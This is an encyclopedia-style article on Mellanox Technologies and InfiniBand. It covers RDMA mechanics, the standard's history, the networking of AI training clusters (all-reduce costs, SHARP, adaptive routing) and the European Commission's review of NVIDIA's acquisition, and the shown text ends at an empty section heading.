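# Mellanox Technologies and InfiniBand in AI cluster networking

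## InfiniBand and the rise of Mellanox, 1999 to 2018

Mellanox Technologies was an Israeli company that made chips, cards, switches and cables for InfiniBand, an open standard for joining many servers into one large computer. Nine engineers founded it in 1999 in Yokneam, near Haifa, and it first became known in supercomputing. NVIDIA, the main maker of the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train AI models, completed its $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox in April 2020 and built its networking business on Mellanox's products.

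The network matters to AI because the largest models need thousands of processors working at once, and those processors spend part of their time waiting for each other's results. InfiniBand was designed before this problem arose, for web servers and databases, and its designers' plan for it failed within three years.

### What a cluster network does

A cluster is a group of servers that work on one job. Each server has a network adapter (NIC), the card or chip that connects it to the network. Cables connect the adapters to switches, which forward data towards its destination. The fabric consists of the adapters, switches and cables, and the software that runs them.

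A fabric's speed depends on its bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, and its latency, the delay before a small message arrives. The time to move a message is roughly the latency plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth, so latency matters most for small messages and bandwidth for large ones. Between InfiniBand's first generation and its 2018 generation, the data rate of a standard four-lane link rose from 8 to 200 gigabits per second in each direction, and adapter latency fell from about 5 microseconds to under 0.6.

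Communication also creates work for the server's processor, and neither number measures that work. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) is designed to reduce it by letting one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's operating system.

### One RDMA write, step by step

Suppose a program on server A has to place a block of data in the memory of a program on server B.

1. Both programs register the memory they will use. The operating system gives the adapter a map from the program's addresses to physical memory and pins that memory, so that it stays in place. On B, registration also yields a key, which B's program sends to A along with the address of its buffer.
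2. Each program sets up a queue pair, which is its end of the connection: a send queue and a receive queue that hold instructions for the adapter. The queues appear in the program's own address space, so it can use them afterwards without calling the operating system.
3. A's program puts a work request in its send queue, giving the location of the data, B's address and B's key. It then "rings the doorbell", a short write that alerts the adapter.
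4. A's adapter fetches the request and the data, cuts the data into packets of at most 4 kilobytes and sends them. B's adapter checks the key and writes the data straight into B's buffer.
5. B's adapter returns an acknowledgement. A's adapter then adds an entry to a completion queue, where A's program finds it.

The first step, registering memory, is slow, so in *An Introduction to the InfiniBand™ Architecture*, a survey of the new standard, the IBM engineer Pfister expected programs to register large stretches of memory once and reuse them. Each transfer then takes little work. *Scalable Communication Endpoints for MPI+Threads Applications* (2020) counts one write from processor to adapter on the sending side, two memory reads by the adapter and one memory write. B's processor does nothing, so B's program gets no notice that the data has arrived, as *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part III*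 (2026) points out. The program has to check its memory or wait for a separate message.

The same transfer over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, goes through both operating systems. A's program makes a system call, and the operating system copies the data into its own buffer, cuts it into segments, adds headers and passes it to the adapter. *Introduction to InfiniBand™ for End Users* (Grun, 2010) explains that B's adapter puts each arriving packet into a buffer that belongs to the operating system. The TCP software then copies the bytes into the program's memory, and the process repeats until the message is complete. Each copy takes processor time that the program could have used.

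### Why InfiniBand does not drop data

TCP also allows for loss. When a switch has more traffic than it can hold, it drops packets, and the sender detects the loss and resends them. InfiniBand prevents this overflow by having the receiver on each link grant the sender credits for free buffer space. The sender uses up credits as it transmits and stops when it has none, and the receiver grants more as its buffers empty. A network that makes senders wait instead of dropping data is called lossless.

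Credits take time to travel, so each link needs enough buffer space to cover the round trip. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (2023) gives the required space as bandwidth multiplied by round-trip time. A signal takes about a microsecond to go out and back over 100 metres of cable, so a link of 100 gigabits per second needs 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, plus space to cover any delay in the chips. Links inside a machine room therefore need little buffer memory.

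The waiting can spread from switch to switch, though. If one server takes in data too slowly, the switch in front of it fills up and stops granting credits to the switch behind, which fills up in turn. Traffic bound for other servers then gets stuck in the queue. *Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects* (2026) calls this traffic "victim" flows. InfiniBand has a second mechanism to counter this, in which a congested switch marks packets, the destination reports the marks to the source, and the source slows down. How well it works depends heavily on the settings.

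According to *Revisiting Network Support for RDMA* (2018), InfiniBand's designers gave the adapter only a crude way to recover from lost packets because InfiniBand clusters rarely lose any. The receiving adapter discards any packet that arrives out of order, and the sender resends everything from the missing packet onward. This is fine on InfiniBand but causes trouble for RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), which carries the same transport protocol over Ethernet.

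### The plan to replace the server bus

In the late 1990s a server reached its disks and network cards over the PCI bus, a set of shared wires. Devices had to take turns using it, and one faulty device could block the rest. The processor also sat idle while waiting for devices to respond. Pfister analysed a competitor's machine running a database benchmark and found that this waiting took up nearly 30% of processor time.

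Two camps proposed a successor. Intel led Next Generation I/O, with Dell and Sun among its backers, while Compaq, Hewlett-Packard and IBM formed the Future I/O group in January 1999. Tech Monitor reported that critics thought Intel's design was too slow and Future I/O was too far off, too expensive and subject to royalties. The dispute was also about control. An analyst at GartnerGroup said in Redmond Channel Partner's *Intel, Server Vendors Agree on One I/O Standard* (1999) that IBM, Compaq and HP were "tired of Intel controlling their destiny in the server market".

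At the end of August 1999 the two groups agreed to merge. Microsoft also joined, and non-members would pay no licence fee. About 100 engineers from the new InfiniBand Trade Association spent some 14 months writing a specification of roughly 1,500 pages, published in October 2000. InfiniBand was meant to replace PCI inside the server, Fibre Channel in storage and Ethernet in the machine room, as well as to link clusters.

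Pfister gave two reasons for using InfiniBand instead of Ethernet, which everyone already had. The first, which held up well, was that TCP/IP software was too heavy for serious server traffic, and attempts to move nearly all of it onto the adapter had never succeeded commercially. The second was that InfiniBand would soon come built into every server, leaving customers no reason to avoid it, but this depended on the big companies keeping their word.

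In May 2002 Intel cancelled the three InfiniBand chips it had planned. The forecasting firm IDC had once expected 80% of servers to have InfiniBand by 2005, according to eWeek's *Infiniband Future Up in Air as Intel Withdraws* (2002). Intel was cutting costs after its earnings collapsed, and it moved engineers to PCI Express, a faster successor to PCI for use inside the server. That summer Microsoft dropped native InfiniBand support from its coming server version of Windows. Microsoft said customers with tight budgets preferred technologies that built on what they owned, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Backs Away From Infiniband* (2002). InfiniBand required new hardware and software. Meanwhile, the older PCI bus was catching up in speed. It had started at 133 megabytes per second, and its next version was expected to reach 4.3 gigabytes per second.

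By December HP had left too. IBM, Sun and Dell stayed, although eWeek's *Dell, IBM, Sun Step Up for InfiniBand* noted that IBM had stopped developing its own InfiniBand chips. PCI Express went on to connect the components inside the server, including InfiniBand adapters. Karl Walker of HP saw no mass market for InfiniBand in the near term, but he told Boulton (2002), in *InfiniBand Group Sharply, Evenly Divided*, that it might replace proprietary networks and do well in high-performance clusters, as it later did.

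### Mellanox turns to supercomputing

Mellanox's founders came mostly from Intel and from Galileo Technology, an Israeli chip company. Eyal Waldman ran the firm, and Michael Kagan became its chief technology officer. They had set out to build chips for Intel's side in the 1999 standards dispute, but switched to the merged standard and were shipping 10-gigabit InfiniBand products by 2001. Luckily for them, they announced a funding round of about $56 million in February 2002, three months before Intel pulled out. The round's investors came to include Intel and IBM.

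In October 2002, Redmond Channel Partner's *Intel Still Talking About InfiniBand* still listed a dozen smaller firms in Intel's InfiniBand pilot programme, including Mellanox, Topspin and Voltaire. Information Age predicted that such suppliers would struggle to sell anything without Intel and Microsoft.

Supercomputing was still a possible market for InfiniBand because its customers did not need Windows or a mass market. Laboratories had begun to build large machines out of ordinary servers, and the fast networks for them, Myrinet and Quadrics, were proprietary and expensive. Scientific programs on these clusters exchange data through MPI, the Message Passing Interface, and no MPI library existed for InfiniBand. In August 2001 D.K. Panda, a professor at Ohio State University, met Mellanox's head of marketing. Panda's students then wrote an MPI library for InfiniBand, MVAPICH, and released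 it as open-source software at the Supercomputing conference of 2002. NVIDIA's company history, *How RDMA Became the Fuel for Fast Networks*, gives the cost of the work as a few InfiniBand cards, some pizza and some cola. Sandia National Laboratories soon ran MVAPICH on 128 nodes.

*Performance Comparison of MPI Implementations over InfiniBand, Myrinet and Quadrics* (Liu, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2003) compares the three networks on the same eight servers. Its results cover all-reduce, an operation in which every processor contributes numbers and receives the sum across all processors.

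| Network | Latency, small messages (µs) | Peak one-way bandwidth (MB/s) | All-reduce, small messages (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand (Mellanox) | 6.8 | 841 | 46 |
| Myrinet | 6.7 | 235 | 35 |
| Quadrics | 4.6 | 308 | 28 |

In the table, InfiniBand led only in bandwidth. By the rough formula for transfer time, Quadrics was faster for messages below about a kilobyte and InfiniBand was faster for larger ones. The comparison has weaknesses, since eight servers is a small cluster, the Quadrics cards sat in slower slots, and Panda's own group had written the InfiniBand software. But these can't easily account for a bandwidth lead of nearly three to one, which came from an open standard that any company could implement.

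It was unclear whether InfiniBand would work at large scale until Virginia Tech built a supercomputer with it in 2003. Srinidhi Varadarajan, an assistant professor at the university, ordered 1,100 Power Mac desktops from Apple and linked them with InfiniBand. Dror Goldenberg, a Mellanox engineer, spent three weeks at Apple's headquarters helping to write the first InfiniBand drivers for the Mac, then several more weeks in the server room tracking down crashes that occurred only when the whole machine was running. The machine, named System X, reached 10.3 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second) and placed third in the November 2003 TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It cost $5.2 million, compared with an estimated $350 million for the first-place machine, Japan's Earth Simulator. Kagan later called System X "our debut in HPC" (high-performance computing).

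The TOP500 lists show what followed.

| TOP500 list | Systems with InfiniBand | Systems with Gigabit Ethernet, including 10G |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | 181 | 259 |
| November 2015 | 235 | 182 |
| June 2016 | 205 | 218 |

InfiniBand was the most common interconnect on the TOP500 list of supercomputers from 2014 until 2016, when Ethernet overtook it, largely through systems with 10-gigabit links. InfiniBand's share kept falling, to 29.8% of systems by June 2020 (Panda, Subramoni and colleagues, 2020, *The MVAPICH project*). But this measure counts every system equally, regardless of size, and Summit, which took first place in June 2018, used Mellanox's InfiniBand.

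### How an open standard came to have one main supplier

Mellanox listed its shares on Nasdaq in February 2007, raising $102 million at a valuation of a little over $500 million. The number of InfiniBand vendors was already shrinking, and Cisco had bought Topspin. Mellanox began by selling chips but had moved into complete network systems by 2009. In February 2011 it bought the switch maker Voltaire for about $218 million. QLogic was then the only other InfiniBand vendor, and Intel bought its InfiniBand business in January 2012.

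Intel returned to InfiniBand ten years after abandoning it, but used the QLogic technology as a basis for Omni-Path, its own competing supercomputer network. In 2019 it cancelled the second generation of Omni-Path, a year after announcing it. Intel would continue to support the first generation, but the product's future looked bleak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Cancels Omni-Path 200 Fabric and Stops Development*.

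The standard remained open. Any company could still build InfiniBand hardware, and Oracle, which had owned about a tenth of Mellanox since 2010, was reportedly developing its own in 2016. The market was probably too small for more than one supplier. InfiniBand's designers had counted on sales in nearly every server to support several competing chip makers. After 2002, the remaining market was supercomputing and some databases and storage, but each new speed still required a new generation of adapters and switches.

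The specification may have contributed a little by making it harder to mix suppliers. It left routing to each vendor, and Pfister warned that a backup subnet manager (the program that sets up the network and its routes) generally could not take over from another vendor's. But the trade association typically held two events a year at which vendors tested their equipment together, and these barriers look like a minor cause compared with the lack of volume.

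Mellanox also developed Ethernet products. It helped write the RoCE specification, which the trade association published in 2010 and extended in 2014, and its ConnectX adapters could run either InfiniBand or Ethernet. The company was early to Ethernet at 25 gigabits and above, when the operators of the largest data centres were outgrowing 10-gigabit Ethernet. For those customers Mellanox was "the only game in town", the analyst Bob Wheeler recalled in NVIDIA's history. In the same account, from 2020, Kagan said more than half of the TOP500 used Mellanox's RDMA chips. InfiniBand's share was then under 30%, so much of the difference must have been Ethernet systems. In February 2016 Mellanox also bought EZchip, an Israeli maker of processors for Ethernet equipment, for $811 million, nearly a year's revenue for Mellanox.

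Starboard Value, an activist fund, bought 10.7% of Mellanox in November 2017 and in January 2018 criticized its high spending on research and development. The next day Mellanox shut down its work on silicon photonics, chips that send data as light, and announced 100 job cuts in the United States. Waldman said the review of that business had begun in May 2017, before Starboard invested. Starboard then nominated nine candidates to replace the entire board.

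Mellanox and Starboard settled their fight over the board in June 2018. Three directors stepped down, and two of Starboard's candidates and a third person acceptable to both sides replaced them. Mellanox was worth $3.3 billion when the fight began, less than half of what NVIDIA agreed to pay for it fourteen months later.

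## How InfiniBand came to connect GPUs for AI training

Training a neural network on many GPUs creates traffic much like that of the scientific programs laboratories had bought InfiniBand to run. In both cases, all the processors calculate for a while, exchange results and cannot continue until the exchange is complete. But the messages in training are far larger. An all-reduce may carry eight bytes in a fluid simulation and many gigabytes when training a large language model.

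In data parallelism, the simplest method, every GPU holds a copy of the model and works on a different part of the training data. At each step, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers for adjusting the model's parameters. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu et al., 2026) estimates the gradient's size as the number of parameters times the bytes per number. Before updating the model, the GPUs must add up their gradients, in an operation called an all-reduce, to keep their copies identical. No GPU can start the next step without the full sum, so one slow transfer delays them all.

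These transfers cross two networks. A scale-up network, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, joins the GPUs within a server or rack. A scale-out network, which may be InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins the servers or racks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists the NVLink bandwidth of NVIDIA's H100 GPU as 900 gigabytes per second. That figure counts both directions, so the GPU can send 450 gigabytes per second, nine times the 50 that a 400-gigabit InfiniBand port can send.

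Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic on the scale-up network. Tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations of each layer among several GPUs, needs an all-reduce at every layer, so it usually stays within a server. The scale-out network can carry the gradients of data parallelism and the traffic of pipeline parallelism, in which each group of GPUs holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group.

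### What an all-reduce costs

The standard method for large amounts of data arranges N GPUs in a ring. Each GPU cuts its gradient, of size M, into N equal pieces. For N − 1 steps, every GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. Each GPU then holds one finished piece. Another N − 1 steps carry the finished pieces around the ring until every GPU has them all. Each GPU has sent 2(N − 1) pieces of size M/N, so:

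data sent per GPU = 2(N − 1)/N × M

In an all-reduce over a large ring, each GPU sends nearly twice the size of the gradient. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, has a gradient of 140 GB, so each GPU sends about 280 GB. This takes about 5.6 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, which carries 50 GB per second. If the switches add the gradients instead, each GPU sends its gradient once and receives the sum once. The link carries data in both directions at the same time, so the all-reduce takes about 2.8 seconds.

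Each recent generation of InfiniBand has doubled the speed of a standard four-lane link. The table applies the same calculation to each.

| Generation | Announced | Link speed | 140 GB all-reduce, ring | 140 GB all-reduce, summing in switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDR | November 2016 | 200 Gb/s | 11.2 s | 5.6 s |
| NDR | November 2020 | 400 Gb/s | 5.6 s | 2.8 s |
| XDR | March 2024 | 800 Gb/s | 2.8 s | 1.4 s |

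For this one operation, then, summing in the switches is worth as much as a new generation of links.

The example exaggerates the delay because it sends the whole gradient through one link. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, too little to hold this model. If the model is split among a server's eight GPUs, each has only an eighth of the gradient to send, and the delay falls from 5.6 seconds to 0.7. Roitman gets almost the same figure, 0.69 seconds for 64 GPUs, by dividing the traffic among a server's eight links. With one second of calculation per step, that delay would take up 41% of each step.

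Overlapping communication with calculation reduces the delay further. The GPUs calculate the gradient layer by layer and can start sending the finished layers while they work on the rest. Only the communication that doesn't overlap with calculation makes the training step longer.

Even so, bandwidth makes a large difference to training speed. *TRANSIT* (2026) compares training at 400 and 100 gigabits per second per adapter. The faster network made training 1.5 times as fast with the model's parameters and gradients spread over 24 GPUs, and 2.4 times as fast on 16 GPUs with tensor parallelism added. The paper also proposes reducing the bandwidth needed by using fewer GPUs and keeping some of the data in the servers' main memory. At 100 gigabits per second, eight GPUs using main memory this way did 44% more work per GPU than sixteen that did not.

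### GPUDirect RDMA

Ordinary RDMA moves data between the main memories of two servers, but a gradient starts and ends in GPU memory. The sending GPU therefore has to copy its data over PCI Express into main memory, where the adapter reads it. The receiving adapter writes the data to the other server's main memory, and a second copy moves it to that server's GPU.

GPUDirect RDMA removes both copies. The program registers a region of GPU memory with the adapter, as it would ordinary memory. When the adapter receives a work request, it reads the data directly from the GPU over PCI Express and sends it. The adapter at the other end writes it directly into the other GPU's memory. The server's processor may still issue the request, but the data never passes through the server's main memory. By 2013 Panda's group at Ohio State was using this method to carry MPI messages between NVIDIA GPUs over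 InfiniBand, seven years before NVIDIA owned Mellanox.

### Adding numbers in the switches

Mellanox's method for summing data in the network is SHARP, the Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol. Graham, Bureddy and colleagues described the first version in 2016 in *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation Protocol (SHArP)*.

1. Management software lays a tree over the network, with servers as the leaves and switches at the branching points. Each job uses the part of the tree that connects its own servers.
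2. Each server sends its numbers to its switch in the tree, with a header giving the type of data and the operation, such as a sum.
3. The switch waits for the numbers from everything below it, adds them and sends one result upward. It adds in a fixed order, because rounding makes a sum of floating-point numbers depend on the order.
4. The switch at the root completes the sum and sends it back down. Each switch on the way copies it to everything below.

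Mellanox built this version for supercomputing. A single operation could handle at most 256 bytes, so the software had to split anything larger. On 128 servers, Graham and colleagues measured an eight-byte all-reduce at 2.83 microseconds, compared with 6.01 for Mellanox's best software method and 11.9 for MVAPICH. At 4,096 bytes, the time fell from 46.9 to 14.5 microseconds. Whole programs gained much less. OpenFOAM, a fluid simulation program that relies on eight-byte sums, ran at most about 5% faster than with the best software method. That figure excludes runs so large that adding processors had already slowed the program down.

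Gradients needed a different design, which came with the HDR switches. *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) Streaming-Aggregation Hardware Design and Evaluation* (Graham, Levi and colleagues, 2020) describes a chain of adders inside the switch that combines packets as they stream through. The first version sent each result down the tree twice, once by a fast but unreliable method and once by a reliable one. This would halve the bandwidth for large data, so the new version sends the result only once, by a reliable method. It also holds data in shared switch buffers while slower servers catch up. The servers can lock the tree first so that a job doesn't occupy the buffers before it is ready. A switch can work on only two such trees at a time.

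On a 200-gigabit network, the new design reached 190 gigabits per second, about 4.5 times the rate of the software method. Most of the test servers could not use the full link because their older PCI Express slots limited the adapters to slightly over 100 gigabits per second.

The gains in AI training were again smaller. On a four-server system, a translation model trained about 10% faster with one adapter per server and 3.7% faster with two. The 10% gain fits the paper's breakdown of training time, in which the share spent on all-reduce fell from 28% to 20%. That drop alone would make the run about 11% faster. Two other models gained 18% on 24 and 32 of NVIDIA's DGX-1 servers, but Graham and colleagues did not analyse those runs. All these figures come from Mellanox employees testing their own product.

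SHARP then became part of ordinary AI systems. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, can use it, so existing training programs need little change. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that many training clusters have deployed it, and NVIDIA supports it on three successive families of InfiniBand switches.

*In-Network Collective Operations* (Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful recent estimate of the value of summing in switches, though the figures are modeled rather than measured. It calculates that an all-reduce of about 8 GB would take 151 milliseconds instead of 352. If communication that cannot overlap with computation takes up 20% of each training step, training gains 11%. Halving the traffic alone would give 176 milliseconds and a gain of 10%, so the estimate is slightly generous. A gain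 of this size can still pay for itself, since the network typically costs less than a fifth of the system.

Hoefler and colleagues expect adoption to be slow, for reasons specific to AI:

- Training increasingly uses numbers of 8 bits or fewer. A sum of many such numbers needs more bits, and sending wider numbers from switch to switch uses up the twofold saving.
- Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, depend on all-to-all exchanges. Every GPU sends different data to every other, so the switches have nothing to add.
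- A switch cannot easily add encrypted numbers, so customers who encrypt their traffic would have to trust the switches with their data.

Several of the paper's writers work for Broadcom, AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which compete with NVIDIA but are also developing switch summing for an open Ethernet standard. These writers think switch summing will work best within a single switch close to the GPUs. NVIDIA has already put SHARP into its NVLink switches, and *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) describes an optional version in UALink, a competing scale-up standard.

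### Adaptive routing

A large cluster has many paths between any two servers. Three levels of 64-port switches can connect 65,536 machines at full bandwidth, but only if the traffic spreads evenly over the paths. Ordinary InfiniBand routing fixes the path to each destination in advance. Ethernet usually picks a path by hashing the addresses in a packet's header to get a path number. Either way, two large transfers can share one link while another is idle.

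Such collisions are a serious problem in training because it produces a few very large flows that start together. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected number of colliding pairs as N(N − 1)/2K when hashing assigns each of N flows to one of K paths with equal probability. Sixteen flows on sixteen paths would produce 7.5 colliding pairs on average. Two flows that share a link each get half its bandwidth, and the all-reduce cannot finish until they do.

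With adaptive routing, the switch chooses a packet's path when the packet arrives. It compares the queues of the ports that lead to the destination and sends the packet through the least busy one. Packets of one message can then arrive out of order, which the original InfiniBand transport does not accept. Mellanox dealt with this in its ConnectX-5 adapters, which can write packets to memory out of order. *NET4EXA* (Martinelli, Ammendola and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in BXI, a European competitor to InfiniBand, where messages that must stay in order keep a fixed route and only packets that tolerate reordering use adaptive routing.

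### Whether training needs low latency

Roitman puts InfiniBand's latency for small messages at 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with about 100 for TCP/IP. This is a large advantage for a program that repeatedly stops to wait for eight-byte sums, but it should matter far less when GPUs combine gradients. A ring of 4,096 GPUs takes 8,190 steps, so at 2 microseconds per step, latency adds about 16 milliseconds to the 5.6 seconds in the worked example.

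Real training, however, mixes large and small transfers, and some of them wait for others. To test the question on real jobs, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, recorded the training of Meta's Llama 70B on 128 GPUs of the Swiss supercomputer Alps and of xAI's Grok-1 on 4,096 GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. They turned each recording into a graph showing which calculations and messages had to wait for which others. An optimisation program then found the shortest possible running time at latencies from 0 to 1 millisecond and bandwidths from 10 to 1,600 gigabits per second.

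Latency had a negligible effect on Llama and Grok at the 1 to 50 microseconds normal for InfiniBand and similar networks. Llama's running time hardly changed until latency reached about 100 microseconds, while Grok began to slow down at about 50. Above 50 microseconds, Grok's longest chain of dependent events contained about 22,500 messages between servers, so each extra microsecond added 22.5 milliseconds to a step of about 11 seconds. At 1 millisecond, the step took 31 seconds.

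Bandwidth greatly affected Llama's running time but hardly affected Grok's, which depended mostly on computation. The importance of bandwidth evidently depends on the model and how engineers split it across GPUs.

At the real network settings, the prediction for Grok on 4,096 GPUs came within 10% of the measured time. The predictions for other settings are best cases, because they leave out congestion and assume a fixed communication schedule. The study also does not test InfiniBand directly, because Alps uses Hewlett Packard Enterprise's Slingshot network and the paper does not name the type of network in Microsoft's cluster.

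Congestion could raise latency enough to slow training. Earlier measurements cited by Bonato and colleagues showed latencies from 1.9 to 132 microseconds on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with HDR InfiniBand, and bandwidth that fell from 395 to 210 gigabits per second. The longest of those delays is well above the latency at which Grok slowed down. In a simple test of occasional delays, raising the latency of 10% of messages from 5 to 250 microseconds slowed Grok by 5%. This probably understates the harm, because the test averages the fast and slow cases, while in real training one late message can hold up every GPU. For AI training, keeping delays short under heavy load therefore looks more valuable than saving another microsecond on an idle network.

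The study also made rough estimates of the cost of bandwidth from list prices for switches and adapters. For Llama, going from 100 to 200 gigabits per second roughly halved the time per step. Going from 800 to 1,600 nearly doubled the cost of the network but saved only a small fraction of the time.

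## NVIDIA's purchase of Mellanox and the conditions China set

NVIDIA and Mellanox signed a merger agreement on 10 March 2019 and announced it the next day. NVIDIA would pay $125 in cash for each Mellanox share, about $6.9 billion in total. Press reports over the previous months had named Intel, Microsoft and the chip maker Xilinx as other possible buyers. According to the European Commission's *Case M.9424* (2019), the decision that cleared the purchase in Europe, NVIDIA defended the deal by arguing that Intel would have been unlikely to leave Mellanox to a competitor if the merger could shut Intel out of the GPU market.

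NVIDIA said it was buying Mellanox because AI and data science would need data centres that work as one giant computer, with vast numbers of processors joined by an intelligent network. It already used Mellanox's technology in its servers. The DGX-1 had eight GPUs and four InfiniBand adapters, and the DGX-2 had sixteen GPUs and eight adapters.

Bera reported for Reuters that US authorities had cleared the deal without conditions and that the European Union and Mexico had approved it in December 2019. China approved it last, on 16 April 2020, and the sale closed on 27 April. Waldman left later that year, and Kagan became NVIDIA's chief technology officer.

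### How the European Commission defined the markets

Mellanox's sales in the European Union were too small for the deal to go to the European Commission automatically. NVIDIA asked the Commission to review the deal because Czechia, Germany and Hungary could otherwise each have reviewed it separately.

The outcome depended partly on how broadly the Commission defined the market, because a broader definition would reduce Mellanox's share. NVIDIA wanted the Commission to treat all data-centre networks as a single market. It argued that Ethernet had caught up with InfiniBand, including in latency, and that customers regularly switched between the two.

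The Commission treated "high performance fabrics" as a separate market from Ethernet. These fabrics included InfiniBand, Intel's Omni-Path and the custom networks that companies such as Cray built for their supercomputers. All the competitors and server makers that gave a view, and most of the end customers, said that some work required such a fabric, usually citing advanced supercomputing and the training of AI models on hundreds or thousands of servers.

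Customers also bought high performance fabrics almost only as whole systems, whereas Ethernet customers could buy adapters and switches from different suppliers. A new supplier would struggle to enter the market. Competitors told the Commission that developing a rival fabric would take at least three years and cost far more than NVIDIA had estimated, and several cited Omni-Path as an example of the difficulty.

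This evidence was stronger for supercomputing than for AI, because the main gap the Commission found between Ethernet and InfiniBand was in latency, which matters less in training.

The public version of the decision gives market shares only as ranges, to protect business secrets.

| Worldwide market, 2018 | Leading supplier | Next largest |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for data centres | NVIDIA, 90–100% | AMD, 5–10% |
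| High performance fabrics | Mellanox, 60–70% | Intel, 20–30% |
| Ethernet adapters of 25 Gb/s and above | Mellanox, 60–70% | Intel, 10–20% |

The figures for fabrics are rough. No sales data existed for that market, so the Commission counted the TOP500 supercomputers that were installed that year and did not use Ethernet. This method counts large and small systems equally and leaves out any AI cluster whose owner did not submit it to the list. Mellanox had less than 5% of the Ethernet switch market.

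### Tying InfiniBand to GPUs

NVIDIA and Mellanox did not compete with each other, so the merger would not remove a competitor from any market. The risk was that NVIDIA would use its strength in one product to sell the other. AMD, which made competing GPUs, and Intel, which was about to, both complained that NVIDIA could use InfiniBand against them. The Commission examined three ways to do this:

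- technical tying, or making Mellanox's network work worse with other companies' GPUs
- contractual tying, or refusing to sell the network to customers who did not also buy NVIDIA's GPUs
- mixed bundling, or charging less for the two together than for each separately

It agreed that Mellanox had enough market power in InfiniBand to influence which GPUs customers bought. Intel had stopped developing Omni-Path, and Cray and the French company Atos sold their fabrics only inside their own machines. But customers for fast Ethernet adapters had several credible suppliers. Mellanox led in those adapters but had not been able to use that lead to sell Ethernet switches, which the same customers needed.

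Technical tying appeared difficult because Mellanox's adapters and NVIDIA's GPUs both connected to the rest of the server through PCI Express, an open standard. In an ordinary server, the adapter communicates with the main processor, which passes commands on to the GPU, so the adapter cannot detect which company made the GPU. Mellanox's PeerDirect software, which allowed direct transfers between adapter and GPU, also used PCI Express and was open source. The Commission accepted that this could change and left open whether NVIDIA would be able to degrade the connection. It concluded that NVIDIA would have no reason to do so, because server makers would reject adapters that did not work with most other equipment.

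Mixed bundling seemed unlikely to succeed. The network cost much less than the GPUs, so even a generous discount on InfiniBand would barely change the price of the whole package. AMD and Intel could also respond by discounting their own packages of CPUs and GPUs.

Contractual tying was the most serious threat, and the Commission could not rule out that NVIDIA would be able to do it. NVIDIA's incentive to do so depended on its profit per server. If the GPUs in a server earn r times as much profit as its network, NVIDIA recovers the profit it loses from tying if it gains at least one GPU order for every r network orders it loses. The decision does not disclose r, but the Commission thought that for InfiniBand the extra GPU profits would, in all likelihood, more than cover the lost network sales.

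The Commission nevertheless decided that NVIDIA would not tie the products, because Intel and AMD, which together made 97% of the main processors in servers, could retaliate. NVIDIA and Mellanox needed advance information about those processors, and early samples of them, to have compatible products ready in time. Intel disagreed, saying that PCI Express required little sharing of information and that, in Mellanox's case, it would have no incentive to hold information back. The threat of retaliation became weaker after 2021, when NVIDIA announced its own server processor, Grace.

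The decision also rested on how much of the GPU market a tie could affect. NVIDIA and Mellanox matched their sales records to find out how many GPUs went into servers connected by InfiniBand. The Commission repeated the analysis with assumptions less favourable to the companies and found that these servers accounted for at most 30% of NVIDIA's data-centre GPU revenue in 2018. Even a completely successful tie would therefore leave at least 70% of the GPU market open to AMD and Intel, or at least 60% if the tie also included Mellanox's fast Ethernet adapters.

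The market was also growing quickly. AMD forecast that GPU sales to data centres could reach $12 billion by 2021, so the Commission expected both rivals to sell enough GPUs to stay in business.

The remaining customers were those who needed InfiniBand and might have to accept GPUs they did not want. The Commission thought NVIDIA would earn more from them by raising the price of InfiniBand than by bundling it with an unwanted GPU, which would make the package less attractive. Mellanox could already raise its prices before the merger. Most customers who had recently found InfiniBand to be their only credible choice told the Commission they were not worried about the deal.

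### Tying GPUs to the network

The Commission also considered the opposite strategy, in which NVIDIA would use its GPUs to sell Mellanox's networks. It concluded that NVIDIA lacked the market power to do this, despite having more than 90% of the GPU market, because AMD was expanding and Intel was about to enter. AMD and Intel had won the contracts to supply GPUs for Frontier and Aurora, two of the largest planned American supercomputers. Most customers who gave a view expected both companies to offer credible alternatives within two or three years.

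Most respondents said that programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, were hard to move to other GPUs. The Commission noted that AMD had a tool for writing programs that ran on both its own and NVIDIA's chips, and that Intel was working on its own software. It concluded that CUDA would not preserve NVIDIA's market power.

NVIDIA's profit per server, earlier a reason to tie GPUs to InfiniBand, was now a reason not to. Most of it came from the GPU, and tying would put that at risk for a smaller profit on the network. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, one of the largest buyers of NVIDIA's GPUs, had just bought Cray, whose Slingshot fabric competed with InfiniBand. It could stop offering NVIDIA's GPUs in its servers.

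These judgements were reasonable given the evidence in 2019, but the forecast of competition was too optimistic. Frontier did run on AMD's GPUs, but Aurora, planned for 2021, did not receive its last Intel GPUs until 2023. The Commission's argument about incentives also assumed that customers would buy another company's GPUs if NVIDIA required them to buy its networking equipment too, which is less likely when GPUs are scarce and competitors are weak.

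The Commission cleared the deal on 19 December 2019, five weeks after NVIDIA formally notified it, and set no conditions.

### China's seven conditions

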